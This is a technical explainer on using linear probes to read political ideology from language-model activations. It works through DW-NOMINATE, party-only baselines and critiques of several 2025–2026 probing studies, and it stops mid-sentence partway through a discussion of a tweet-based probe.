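# Linear probes for political ideology in language models: what they can and cannot show

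## What is a linear probe, and what political scales is it trained on?

A linear probe is a small statistical model that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that text. Training the probe leaves the network unchanged. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, dates the first studies of this kind to 2015, when researchers tested whether numerical representations of single words carried information about grammar and meaning. Since 2025 several groups have applied the method to politics. They take politicians, news outlets or passages of text that already have a position on a left–right scale, and fit a probe to predict that position from a language model's internal numbers.

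A linear probe is trained on a model's activations and a set of human labels, so its results can only be interpreted in terms of what those labels measure.

### Inside the language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model holds a list of numbers that starts as a fixed code for the token, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a communication channel shared by all the components. The running total for one token after one layer is a hidden state. In Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, a hidden state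 has 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

Two sorts of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between tokens: as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out, a head weights the current token and the ones before it, gathers information from their residual streams in those proportions, and adds the result to the current one. A feed-forward block, or MLP, then transforms each token's numbers separately. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, write one layer's update, slightly simplified, as

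$$r_\ell = m_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(m_\ell), \qquad m_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + \sum_k Q_{\ell,k}\,x_{\ell,k}$$

Here $r_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $x_{\ell,k}$ is the output of attention head $k$, and $Q_{\ell,k}$ is a matrix that converts the head's short list of numbers into the longer list used in the residual stream. In the readout after the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a separate list of weights for each possible next token and turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

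Researchers usually record a model's activations at the last token because attention only runs backwards, so only the last token can draw on the whole text. The choice of token affects how well a probe works. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, predicted the publication dates of news headlines noticeably better when they added a full stop to each headline and probed that token.

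A researcher can probe the hidden state or the output of a single attention head. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so Kim and colleagues fitted 1,024 separate probes to it. With that many probes, some of the best one's lead over the others is likely to be luck. Probing requires access to a model's activations, so the political studies use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

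### The probe itself

Call the recorded activation $x$, a list of $d$ numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

When the label $y$ is a continuous score, such as a senator's position between −1 and 1, the usual method is ridge regression. It picks the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

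The sum is the squared error over the training examples, and the remaining term penalizes large weights, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because, with 4,096 weights and only a few hundred politicians, infinitely many sets of weights would fit every label exactly, even if the labels were random.

For a label with two values, such as Democrat or Republican, the tool is logistic regression. It passes the same weighted sum through a curve that runs from 0 to 1,

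$$P(\text{Republican}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

and picks the weights that make the true party labels as probable as possible, usually with a similar penalty. Under either method the weights $w$ also describe an arrow in the space of activations. This arrow is the probe direction, and the projection of an activation onto it is the probe score.

Researchers keep the probe simple because a more flexible one may learn the task by itself, in which case its success reveals little about the language model. Belinkov reviews a control that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, which gives every word a random label and trains the probe on those labels to measure how well it can do by memorising. Linear probes tended to do much better on the real labels than on the random ones, while the gap was small for non-linear probes. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued instead that a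 researcher who wants to know how much information an activation contains should use the most powerful probe available. The political studies are mostly about how accessible the information is, and a linear probe is better suited to measuring that.

Because a probe can memorise its training data, researchers also fit it on one part of the data and test it on another. Kim and colleagues randomly split their 552 US lawmakers into two halves, trained a probe on each half, and tested it on the other. Leaving out a whole category, such as a country or a party, is a harder test than a random split, in which the test cases resemble the training cases.

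Three measures recur in the results. Spearman correlation measures how closely the order of the probe scores matches the order of the labels. It is 1 when the orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. AUC (area under the curve) applies to two-way labels and is the chance that a randomly picked Republican has a higher probe score than a randomly picked Democrat, so guessing gives 0.5. R-squared (R²) is the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for. It depends on the values themselves, not only their order, and can fall below zero on new data if the predictions are worse than guessing the average.

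### A worked example

Suppose each of a model's hidden states has only two numbers, and the trained probe has weights $w = (0.4, -0.2)$ and bias $b = 0$. The probe scores four speakers who were not in its training data as follows.

| Speaker | Party | Hidden state | Probe score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Democrat | (−0.5, 1.0) | 0.4 × (−0.5) − 0.2 × 1.0 = −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Boyd | Democrat | (−1.0, 0.5) | 0.4 × (−1.0) − 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.3 |
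| Cole | Republican | (0.5, 0.0) | 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.0 = 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Dunn | Republican | (1.0, −0.5) | 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.5 | 0.6 |

The order from left to right is Boyd, Ames, Cole, Dunn by probe score and Ames, Boyd, Cole, Dunn by label. Both Republicans score above both Democrats, so the AUC is 1, the maximum. The Spearman correlation is 0.8 because the probe scores put Ames and Boyd in the opposite order from the labels. The squared errors add up to 0.10 and the total variation in the labels is 0.90, so R² is about 0.89.

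So a probe can separate the parties perfectly and still get the order within a party wrong. Doubling every probe score in the example keeps the order, AUC and Spearman the same, but R² drops to 0.22. Kim and colleagues saw the same effect in real data. When they cubed the lawmakers' scores, which squeezes moderates together but preserves the order, their best probes still reached a rank correlation of about 0.84, while R² fell from around 0.8 to around 0.6.

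### Where the human scores come from

The standard label for American politicians is their DW-NOMINATE score. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the scoring method in the 1980s. It uses only recorded votes in Congress, known as roll calls.

McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2009), in *X-Politics*, use a road atlas to explain how votes can be turned into an ideological map. With a ruler and compass, one can redraw a map from the table of driving distances at the back of the atlas. Votes give a similar table, of how often each pair of senators disagrees. If two senators both vote on 500 roll calls and take opposite sides on 200 of them, their disagreement score is 0.40. In the Senate of 1967–68, the two Alabama Democrats, John Sparkman and Lister Hill, had a score of 0.10 with each other, while Sparkman and Ernest Gruening, a Democrat from Alaska, had a score of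 0.49. Political scientists make the ideological map by placing all the senators so that the distances between them match their disagreement scores as well as possible. The arithmetic doesn't label either end "liberal", so political scientists name the axis afterwards by looking at who sits where.

NOMINATE fits the votes directly, without the table. Each roll call gets a cutting line across the map, with a predicted yes on one side and a predicted no on the other. A legislator on the line is equally likely to vote yes or no, and the farther she is from it, the more likely she is to vote as predicted. The method searches for the positions and lines that make the actual votes most probable. For the Senate's passage of the Open Housing Act of 1968, by 71 votes to 20, the fitted line puts only three senators on the wrong side. The "DW" version (dynamic, weighted) also lets each member's position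 move along a straight line over a career, which makes different Congresses comparable. Its first dimension runs from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and McCarty and colleagues report that a single dimension accounted for about 93% of voting choices in the Congress of 2007–08. The scores are estimates, and Voteview's *DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors* notes that recent members' scores change slightly whenever the project adds a new Congress, because the method uses each member's entire voting history.

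People often call these numbers ideology scores, but the term is imprecise. *Do the coordinates represent ideology?*, a page in a DW-NOMINATE software package's documentation, lists party pressure and constituent demands as other influences on a legislator's position, and notes that researchers often prefer the more neutral term "ideal point" in formal work.

The best-known legislator whose NOMINATE score doesn't fit her politics is Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat on the left of her party. Lewis's *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates* lists her at −0.330, which makes her only the 29th most liberal of the 58 first-term House Democrats with a score in the 2019–21 Congress. Her score is this moderate because of a handful of votes. For example, she and three allies were the only Democrats to vote against an emergency spending bill in 2019,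 alongside nearly every Republican. Their reasons were presumably quite different from the Republicans', but NOMINATE uses only the votes, so it counts theirs as conservative.

Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, fitted a related model that allows for protest votes against one's own party. In the House of 2021–22, the standard version of that model ranked the six members of the "Squad", the progressive group around Ocasio-Cortez, between 56th and 187th most liberal. The adjusted version ranked them among the seven most liberal members. The correction is smaller with NOMINATE's own formula. Kim and colleagues took their probe's labels from the Congress of 2019–21, one of the Congresses where Fowler and Lewis find that protest votes distort the standard scores most. A probe that placed Ocasio-Cortez on the far left would therefore score worse against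 those labels, even though most observers of Congress would accept that placement.

Opinion surveys produce a different sort of scale by combining people's answers about issues such as taxes, abortion and immigration into a single position. Respondents face no pressure from a party whip, but the pollster decides which questions count, and ordinary citizens are much less consistent than legislators. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites foundational research in which fewer than 20% of voters held ideologically consistent views. Somebody who wants high taxes and a ban on abortion may land in the middle of the scale next to somebody who wants low taxes and legal abortion, though they disagree on both issues.

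Another kind of political scale comes from labels that annotators give to texts. Ad Fontes Media, a company that rates American news outlets, has at least three analysts read each article, one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning. It then combines the article ratings into a score for the outlet. Such a score measures how readers perceive the writing. It can reflect tone and choice of subject, which a roll-call score cannot, but it depends on what the analysts consider the centre.

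Any of these scales will put most Democrats to the left of most Republicans, so they look interchangeable across Congress as a whole. They agree less within each party. Fowler and Lewis cite earlier findings that, among members of the same party, roll-call scores correlate only weakly with scores based on campaign donations. The claim that a probe "predicts ideology" is therefore incomplete without saying which scale the labels came from and whether the result holds within a single party.

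### The linear representation hypothesis

A linear probe can succeed only if the information lies along a straight line in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that it often does. Under this hypothesis, a network encodes a concept as a direction, and the farther an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the idea to a 2013 finding that the step from "king" to "queen" in word representations was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". They distinguish a strong version, in which every concept a network uses has a direction, from a weak version, in which some do. There are mechanical reasons to expect at least the weak version to hold. The readout is itself a weighted sum, and *Understanding Unreliability of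 Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that networks consist largely of operations that can handle directions with little distortion.

Most of the evidence that made the hypothesis popular among language model researchers dates from 2023. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* identified a single direction running from negative to positive feeling. Removing it from a model's activations eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy at judging whether film reviews were favourable.

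Gurnee and Tegmark did the same for geography and dates, predicting numbers instead of categories. They fed place names to Llama 2 models and used ridge regression to train linear probes that predict latitude and longitude from the hidden states. For places around the world, the linear probe on the largest model had an R² of 0.91, and a non-linear probe did only slightly better, at 0.93. For the years in which historical figures died, the linear probe's R² was 0.84.

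Gurnee and Tegmark considered whether their model might represent only which country each place is in. A probe could then learn each country's coordinates from the training labels and combine them to predict locations. To test this, they left whole countries out of the training data. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to a place's true location than its own predicted position was, with 0.5 as chance. Error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, which is clearly worse but still far better than chance. Political probes face the same problem, because a model might represent only party membership and the probe could learn each party's position from the labels.

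*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested how well one could predict the same data without a language model. Short letter sequences from the place names predicted locations on the world map with an R² of 0.61, presumably because names look different in different languages. Garg calls this baseline the floor. Across the world and US datasets, the hidden states still closed between 63% and 77% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score, so the main result holds there. It does not hold for places within New York City, where the letters alone gave an R² of 0.33 and the largest model gave 0.36, too close to tell apart. An R² or a correlation for a political probe also needs to be compared with a floor, such as how well one could predict the same scores from the politician's name or the wording of the speech.

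The strong version of the hypothesis has since failed. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including days of the week, which some models represent as a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that one direction may not fully capture even sentiment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that linearity is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

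Whether it holds for a given concept can also depend on how the researcher describes the concept. Lee and colleagues recount experiments on a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces were right only 62–75% of the time, but accuracy reached 99% when the pieces were labeled "mine" and "yours" relative to the player to move. A weak result from a liberal–conservative probe could likewise mean that the model represents political differences using a distinction other than liberal versus conservative.

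### Four claims to keep apart

Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often confuses whether a concept is linearly decodable from a model's activations with whether the model's later computation uses it. Political probing also raises the questions of how the model's representation compares with the structure of human political views and where the model itself stands politically. Each of these four questions needs its own evidence.

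1. Ideology is decodable. A linear probe predicts the labels of new cases from the activations, and does so better than one could from party or wording alone.

2. The structure resembles the human one. People, parties or texts that are close in ideological space are also close in the model's activations, along similar axes. Good probe scores do not establish this, because training pushes a probe to reproduce whatever scale it receives. If the ingredients of DW-NOMINATE lie scattered about the hidden state, regression will assemble them.

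3. The model uses it. This requires an intervention: change the activation along the probe direction, by steering or ablation, and check whether the output changes to match. Belinkov describes experiments in which Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a property could not help with the task, and probes could still recover the property.

4. It reveals the model's own politics. A model that can write a plausible speech for Elizabeth Warren and another for Ted Cruz must carry information about both senators, and a probe score from the middle of the Cruz speech is a measurement of Cruz. To get from there to a leaning of the model's own, one would have to show what the score means when the model is speaking for nobody in particular.

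## Can a liberal–conservative scale be read from a model's hidden states?

Kim and colleagues believed they were the first to look for a liberal–conservative direction inside language models. Their probes predicted where members of Congress fall on the DW-NOMINATE scale, with rank correlations between about 0.85 and 0.89. But a list of members' parties would score about 0.87 on the same test, so these correlations give little evidence of whether the probes found anything finer than party.

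### The experiment

Kim and colleagues used three open-weight chat models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2 chat, Mistral 7B Instruct and Vicuna. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, so its result is not fully independent of Llama 2's. They wrote one prompt for each of 552 politicians from the Congress of 2019–21. The total exceeds the 535 seats in Congress because it includes non-voting delegates, replacements for members who left, and the president. They chose that Congress because it ended before September 2022, the cutoff for Llama 2's training data.

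Each prompt contains a request for a statement by the politician, followed by the start of an answer, "In 2019, [name] said that". At this point the model has processed the name but has not yet generated any of the statement. Kim and colleagues recorded the output of every attention head at the last token and fitted a separate ridge regression to each head. They therefore probed each head's contribution to the hidden state, not the hidden state as a whole.

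Each head's output in these models has 128 numbers, and each training half had 276 lawmakers. The ridge penalty made only a small difference, even though fitting 128 weights to 276 examples risks overfitting. The best head in Llama 2 had a Spearman correlation of 0.818 with no penalty and 0.854 with the chosen penalty.

| Spearman correlation with the human scores | Llama 2 chat | Mistral | Vicuna |
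|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head, linear probe | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Best single head, non-linear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Average of the 32 best heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Same 32 heads, applied to news outlets | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |

Most of the best heads are in the middle layers, which researchers often credit with handling abstract concepts. But the information is spread across many heads. In Llama 2, the tenth-best head reached 0.837, and averaging the predictions of the best 512 heads, half of the model's total, gave 0.848.

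Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, replicated this result, getting the same figure of 0.854 for Llama 2's best head. Two newer models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, reached 0.881 and 0.833. Across three Congresses from 1999 to 2005, the best heads in the three models scored between 0.798 and 0.874. All of these models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and Nourji warns, as do Kim and colleagues, that larger ones might differ.

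### Checks on the probe

To test how well the best of 1,024 heads could do by chance, Kim and colleagues randomly shuffled the scores among the lawmakers and retrained the probes. The correlation fell to about 0.15.

If none of 1,024 probes captured ideology, the best one would still typically show a correlation of about 0.14 by chance. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of 552 people has a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the largest of 1,024 independent draws is typically a little over three standard deviations above zero. Heads in the same model are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but picking the best head clearly can't account for a correlation of 0.85.

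Comparing the linear probe with a non-linear one, a small neural network trained on the same activations, tests whether the relationship is linear. Kim and colleagues count a concept as linearly represented if a linear probe predicts it well and a non-linear probe does no better. The non-linear probe scored 0.011 higher than the linear one in Vicuna, 0.008 lower in Mistral and practically the same in Llama 2, so the concept meets their definition. But the test can't show which concept the probes are detecting. Party membership would also pass, because a linear probe is enough to separate two groups that lie apart.

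They also trained probes on distorted versions of the scores. A probe's success on the original DW-NOMINATE scores would mean much less if it could fit any function of them equally well. Cubing the scores barely lowered the rank correlations, but replacing each score $y$ with $\sin(10y)$ lowered them to between 0.53 and 0.56 for the best heads. This function goes through about three full cycles between −1 and 1, so two senators with similar scores can end up with very different values.

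The probes follow the original scale better than a scrambled one, but these checks don't show whether the probes track positions along the whole scale or only separate its two halves.

### How well would party alone do?

A predictor that gives every Democrat the same score and every Republican the same higher score does not distinguish moderates from radicals, yet its Spearman correlation with DW-NOMINATE is still high. If every Democrat is to the left of every Republican, one can calculate the correlation exactly.

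That condition holds in the modern Congress. Pew Research Center's *The polarization in today's Congress has roots that go back decades* reports that the parties stopped overlapping on DW-NOMINATE in the House in 2002 and in the Senate in 2004. In 1971–72, 144 House Republicans were less conservative than the most conservative Democrat.

Line up all the members from left to right and let $u$ be a member's place in the line, from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right. Let $z$ be 0 for a Democrat and 1 for a Republican, and let $p$ be the share of Democrats. Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation between ranks, so here it is the correlation between $u$ and $z$. (Giving tied members their average rank only rescales $z$, which doesn't affect a correlation.)

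The places are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, so the variance of $u$ is $1/12$. The variance of $z$ is $p(1-p)$. Democrats fill the line from 0 to $p$, so their average place is $p/2$. Republicans fill the rest, and their average place is $(1+p)/2$. The gap between those averages is always one half, whatever the size of the parties. The covariance of a two-valued variable with anything else is $p(1-p)$ times the gap between the group averages, which makes it $p(1-p)/2$ here. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

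$$\rho_{\text{party}} = \frac{p(1-p)/2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\sqrt{1/12}} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

For two equal parties this is $\sqrt{0.75}$, or 0.866, and for a 55–45 split it is 0.862. A reader can check this by hand with three Democrats and three Republicans, though the correlation is then slightly higher, at 0.878, because the group is so small.

In 2019–21, Democrats held the House and Republicans held the Senate, and the overall split was close to even, so the party list gets about 0.866. The best single heads got slightly less, from 0.846 to 0.861. The 32-head averages got 0.864 to 0.885, with one just below the party list and two above it. Kim and colleagues' probes therefore predict DW-NOMINATE about as well as a party list does.

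The probes may contain more than party, since the party list has an unfair advantage in this comparison. It gives all Democrats the same rank, so it loses nothing for putting them in the wrong order. A ridge probe gives each person a slightly different number, so it can lose accuracy by misordering people within a party.

Suppose a probe separates the parties cleanly but orders the members of each party at random. Its ranks now have variance $1/12$, the same as the true ranks, and the covariance between them is $p(1-p)$ times one half squared. The correlation is therefore $3p(1-p)$ without the square root, or only 0.75 for equal parties. If the probe does get the order within each party partly right, with a rank correlation of $r$ in both, the formula becomes

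$$\rho = 3p(1-p) + \left[p^3 + (1-p)^3\right] r$$

For parties of equal size, that is $0.75 + 0.25r$. Putting in the 32-head results and solving for $r$ gives 0.48 for Llama 2, 0.46 for Mistral and 0.54 for Vicuna. These values assume that the probes never place a Democrat to the right of a Republican, which is probably a little too generous.

So there is some order within the parties, but $r$ comes from an idealised formula, and even a correct $r$ would not show what produces the order. Region could produce some of it. In the House of 2021–22, according to Pew Research Center, Republicans from the former Confederate states averaged 0.57 and other Republicans about 0.46. A probe that detected "Republican" and "Southern" as separate facts would get some of the Republican order right without anything like a graded scale. Detecting "Southern" would not help it order Democrats, whose Southern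 and non-Southern averages were practically identical.

The obvious remedy is to report the correlation within each party, but Kim and colleagues do not give it in the paper or its appendix. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (Wu, Tucker, Nagler and colleagues, 2023) shows how much difference it can make. They had ChatGPT compare senators two at a time and turned its answers into a ranking, without using any activations. The resulting scores correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967 across the whole Senate, but at 0.838 among Democrats and only 0.649 among Republicans. ChatGPT could evidently tell moderates from radicals to some extent, so it is quite possible that the smaller models can as well. But a reader who saw only the Senate-wide figure would greatly overestimate how well ChatGPT ranked Republicans.

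### Party alone on the distorted labels

The same question applies to the checks with altered labels. Would a predictor limited to party have passed them too?

Answering this requires an assumption about how scores vary within each party. Pew Research Center puts the average House Democrat at about −0.38 and the average House Republican at almost 0.51 in the 2021–22 Congress, the one right after the Congress Kim and colleagues used. Suppose the parties are equal in size and each party's scores form a bell curve around its average, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The table below compares the best heads with a predictor that gives each member their party's average label.

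| Labels | Best heads, Spearman | Party only, Spearman | Best heads, R² | Party only, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.85–0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82–0.83 | 0.92 |
| Cubed | 0.84–0.86 | 0.87 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.60 |
| Sine | 0.53–0.56 | 0.46 | 0.26–0.30 | 0.22 |
| Shuffled | 0.14–0.16 | 0 | 0.01–0.03 | 0 |

The party-only columns are estimates, but they look similar to the results for the real probes. On the original scores, party averages would have a clearly higher R² than the best heads. For the two to match, the standard deviation within each party would have to be around 0.2. With that much spread, a few Democrats would probably land to the right of a few Republicans, which Pew Research Center says no longer happens.

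The sine labels still carry a party signal. At the Democratic average, $\sin(10y)$ is about +0.61, and at the Republican average it is about −0.93. Most of the scrambling happens within the parties, so a good part of the gap between them survives. Party alone has a correlation of about 0.46 with the sine labels. That figure would fall to 0.35 if the standard deviation within each party were 0.15, and rise to 0.53 if it were 0.12. A linear predictor based on every member's true DW-NOMINATE score would do only slightly better than party alone, with a correlation of about 0.49.

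None of the tests with distorted labels could show whether the probe had found a graded scale or only a party label. Shuffling the scores among all 552 lawmakers breaks their link to party as well as their order within each party. A more useful control would shuffle them only within each party. A probe that relied on party would then do as well as before, while one that had found a graded scale would do worse. Another option would be to train the probe only on Democrats and test whether it puts Republicans in the right order.

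### Did the model memorise the names?

Another objection, which Kim and colleagues raise themselves, is that the models may have memorised lawmakers' DW-NOMINATE scores. The scores are public and were probably in the training data, and the prompt contains little besides a politician's name. Testing the probe on lawmakers it wasn't trained on does not rule this out, because the language model was still trained on text about them.

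A 7-billion-parameter model seems unlikely to have memorized several hundred decimal numbers verbatim. It is much more plausible that the model links each name to the politician's party, state and general reputation, which a linear probe can add up into a decent estimate of the score. If so, the probe has found facts about well-known people, which don't necessarily have anything to do with the political content of a text.

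Nourji tested how much the name contributes. The new prompt used the same politicians' names but asked the model to output only each name spelled backwards, a task that doesn't involve politics. Probes trained on the resulting activations still had rank correlations of 0.771 in Llama 2, 0.682 in Llama 3.1 and 0.692 in Qwen 2.5.

So most of the signal is present as soon as the model reads the name. These correlations are close to the 0.75 that a probe would get by separating the parties and ordering the members of each at random, which suggests that the name mostly conveys party.

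Some of it might not require the model to recognise the person. Nearly half of House Democrats in 2021–22 were Black, Hispanic, or Asian or Pacific Islander, by Pew Research Center's count, while very few Southern Republicans were, so a surname alone is a clue to party. Garg's baseline measured how much the letters of place names predict by themselves. Nourji's control can't do this for politicians' names, because the model can still recognise the politician. Nourji lists tests on non-politicians' names and analyses that control for party among the work still needed.

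The political prompt raised the correlation by 0.08 in Llama 2, 0.20 in Llama 3.1 and 0.14 in Qwen 2.5. It also changed which heads did best. When Nourji ranked all the heads by how well they predicted ideology, the rankings for different Congresses correlated at 0.95 to 0.99, but the rankings from the name-spelling task and the political prompts correlated at only 0.48 to 0.62. Asking for a political statement seems to bring political information into heads that otherwise carry less of it. The pooled correlations don't show whether that extra information is about ideology or just makes party easier to read.

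### From politicians to news outlets

Kim and colleagues respond to the memorisation objection mainly by testing their lawmaker probes on news outlets. They took the 400 most popular American news outlets rated by Ad Fontes Media and rescaled the ratings to run from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The new prompt asked for a statement from an American news source and began the answer with the outlet's name and "reported that". They then averaged the predictions of the probes for the 32 heads that had worked best for lawmakers, without retraining them.

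The rank correlations with the Ad Fontes ratings were 0.798 for Llama 2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that the probes only recover memorised DW-NOMINATE scores. Those scores are calculated from roll-call votes, so Fox News doesn't have one, and a memorised score for Ted Cruz wouldn't help to place it. The Ad Fontes ratings also come from a different procedure, in which analysts read articles. Some of what the probes learned from lawmakers therefore applies to news organisations as well.

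The outlet result is weaker evidence against the looser version, in which the direction stands for association with one party or the other. A name like Fox News can bring up "popular with Republicans" just as a senator's name brings up "Republican", so such a direction would order the outlets fairly well. The formula from the party calculation applies here too, because it needs only two groups that don't overlap. Sorting the 400 outlets correctly into a left half and a right half, with no finer distinctions, would give 0.866, and the probes scored lower than that.

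The probes also fail to put the outlets on the same scale as the politicians. In Kim and colleagues' plots, the predictions for outlets run from roughly −0.4 to 0.4 in Llama 2, although the ratings run from −1 to 1. In Mistral the predictions run from about −0.2 to 0.6, so they are also shifted to the right. A probe score of zero, which is supposed to be the centre for politicians, therefore isn't necessarily the centre for anything else. Spearman correlation doesn't reflect either problem because it uses only the order.

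With pictures, probes can be tested without a written name in the prompt. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis supervised by Schein, Zhang (2026) applied probes trained on text to Qwen3-VL, which accepts both images and text. Zhang showed the model 550 official portraits of members of Congress, asked for a one-sentence description of each, and computed probe scores for the image tokens. The average score for a portrait correlated at 0.54 with the member's DW-NOMINATE score. For 1,367 images that members had posted on Twitter, including rallies, graphics and memes, the correlation was 0.58 after averaging scores by member.

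Zhang accepts that DW-NOMINATE is strongly correlated with party, and argues that the model places identity, party, ideology and visual style along a shared direction. That may be right, but the portraits are weak evidence that ideology is part of it. Zhang allows that the model may recognise some of the faces, in which case a face identifies the politician just as a name would. The difference between the parties' portraits was also largest around eye level, which is more consistent with the model recognising faces than with it responding to, say, a flag in the background. The Twitter images are more interesting because many of them are not portraits, though Zhang notes that the model may have seen some of them in training.

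### Colouring an essay word by word

Kim and colleagues ran the test that relies least on names, but it also has the least measurement to support it. They had the models write essays on nine contested issues, including abortion, immigration and gun control. The prompts asked for an essay or an overview and mentioned no politician, party or news outlet. As the model wrote, they computed a probe score at every token and coloured the token blue for liberal or red for conservative.

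In an essay by Mistral, a passage reporting that immigration's supporters see "many benefits" is blue, and the remark that "immigration can cause problems" is red. On abortion, a woman's right to make decisions about her own body is blue, and a description of abortion as ending a human life is red. The colour changes within a single essay as it moves from one side's arguments to the other's. Neither a lookup table of politicians' scores nor a fixed reputation attached to the prompt could produce that change, since the prompt stays the same throughout.

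If this holds up, it is the best evidence in the paper that the direction is related to political positions and not only to who is speaking. But the examples are hand-picked, the published picture comes from one head of one model, and the paper doesn't report how often the colours agree with a human reader's judgement. Kim and colleagues describe the results as qualitative and leave a systematic evaluation to future work. Their steering experiment also uses prompts without names, but it tests whether the direction affects what the model writes, not whether the colours are accurate.

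The probe's zero point may also not mark neutral text in an essay. Kim and colleagues trained the probe at a single point in a fixed prompt, the word "that", and then applied it to every word of a free-flowing essay. In Mistral, the probe's predictions for news outlets had already shifted to the right, so a reddish word in a Mistral essay might be neutral. Comparing two passages in the same essay is safer than reading the colour of either one alone.

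A proper test would not be hard to run. Raters who can't see the colours would mark each sentence as left, right or neither, and the researcher would compute how often a right-leaning sentence has a higher probe score than a left-leaning one on the same issue. The test would also need sentences that use one side's typical vocabulary to argue for the other side, because a probe that only reacts to phrases like "human life" would colour those sentences wrongly.

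## Does the probe find ideology, or party, topic and style?

Kim and colleagues trained their probes on prompts that contained little besides a politician's name. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, instead used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, without their names. The resulting probe distinguishes Republican from Democratic tweets very well, with an AUC of 0.935 on tweets outside its training data. But the tweets were labeled only by party, and Tam reports no checks that would separate political positions from the writers' habits, topics and formats.

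### The tweet probe

The tweets date from September 2016 to February 2023. Tam ran each one through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and recorded the hidden state at the last token in each of the model's 32 layers. For each layer, Tam fitted a separate logistic regression to predict the tweet author's party from the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state. Tam preferred tweets to roll-call scores because language models produce language, and votes carry no information about how partisans talk.

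In the first few layers, the AUC is between 0.53 and 0.70, not far above chance. It rises to 0.89 by layer 13, passes 0.92 at layer 14 and reaches 0.945 by the last layer. From layer 14 on, probes trained on different parts of the data point in nearly the same direction.

Tam concentrates on layer 18, where the direction is stable and enough layers remain for an intervention to affect the output. The abstract reports an AUC of 0.945 for this layer, but that figure comes from projecting the tweets onto the final probe direction, so it presumably includes tweets the probe was trained on. The cross-validated AUC, 0.935, is the better one to quote.

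The climb in AUC after the early layers does not by itself show the shift from words to abstract politics that Tam describes, because the AUC would rise even if the model only gathered the tweet's vocabulary into the last token. In the early layers, attention has barely begun to bring in information from the rest of the tweet. Many tweets in this dataset also end in a shortened link, so the last token is often a fragment of a random string. The early layers are therefore a poor measure of how much the words alone reveal.

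### Why 64.4% and 0.945 are not comparable

Tam also asked the model directly which party each tweet's author belonged to, and it was right 64.4% of the time. Tam concludes from the gap between this figure and an AUC of 0.945 that the model holds far more partisan information than it reports, but part of the gap arises because accuracy and AUC measure different things. Accuracy is the share of tweets classified correctly, while AUC is the share of Republican–Democrat pairs ranked in the right order. If the two parties' probe scores formed bell curves of equal width, and the parties tweeted equally often, an AUC of 0.935 would correspond to an accuracy of about 86%.

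Accuracy also depends on the threshold for choosing between the two answers. Suppose the model ranks the tweets exactly as well as the probe does but names one party too often. It could then classify almost all of that party's tweets correctly but only 29% of the other's, for an overall accuracy of 64%, and its AUC would still be 0.935. The probe was also trained on roughly 150,000 labelled tweets in each round of cross-validation, while the model answered without any examples. A fairer comparison would compute the model's AUC from the probabilities it assigns to the answers "Republican" and "Democrat".

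Tam's own explanation is that many tweets carry no partisan signal, which lowers accuracy but does not penalize the probe. The example is Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky, who tweets "Happy Festivus" every December. Blank tweets do lower an AUC, however, and one can work out by how much. Let a share $q$ of each party's tweets contain no clue at all, and let every other tweet give away its author's party for certain. The best possible results are then

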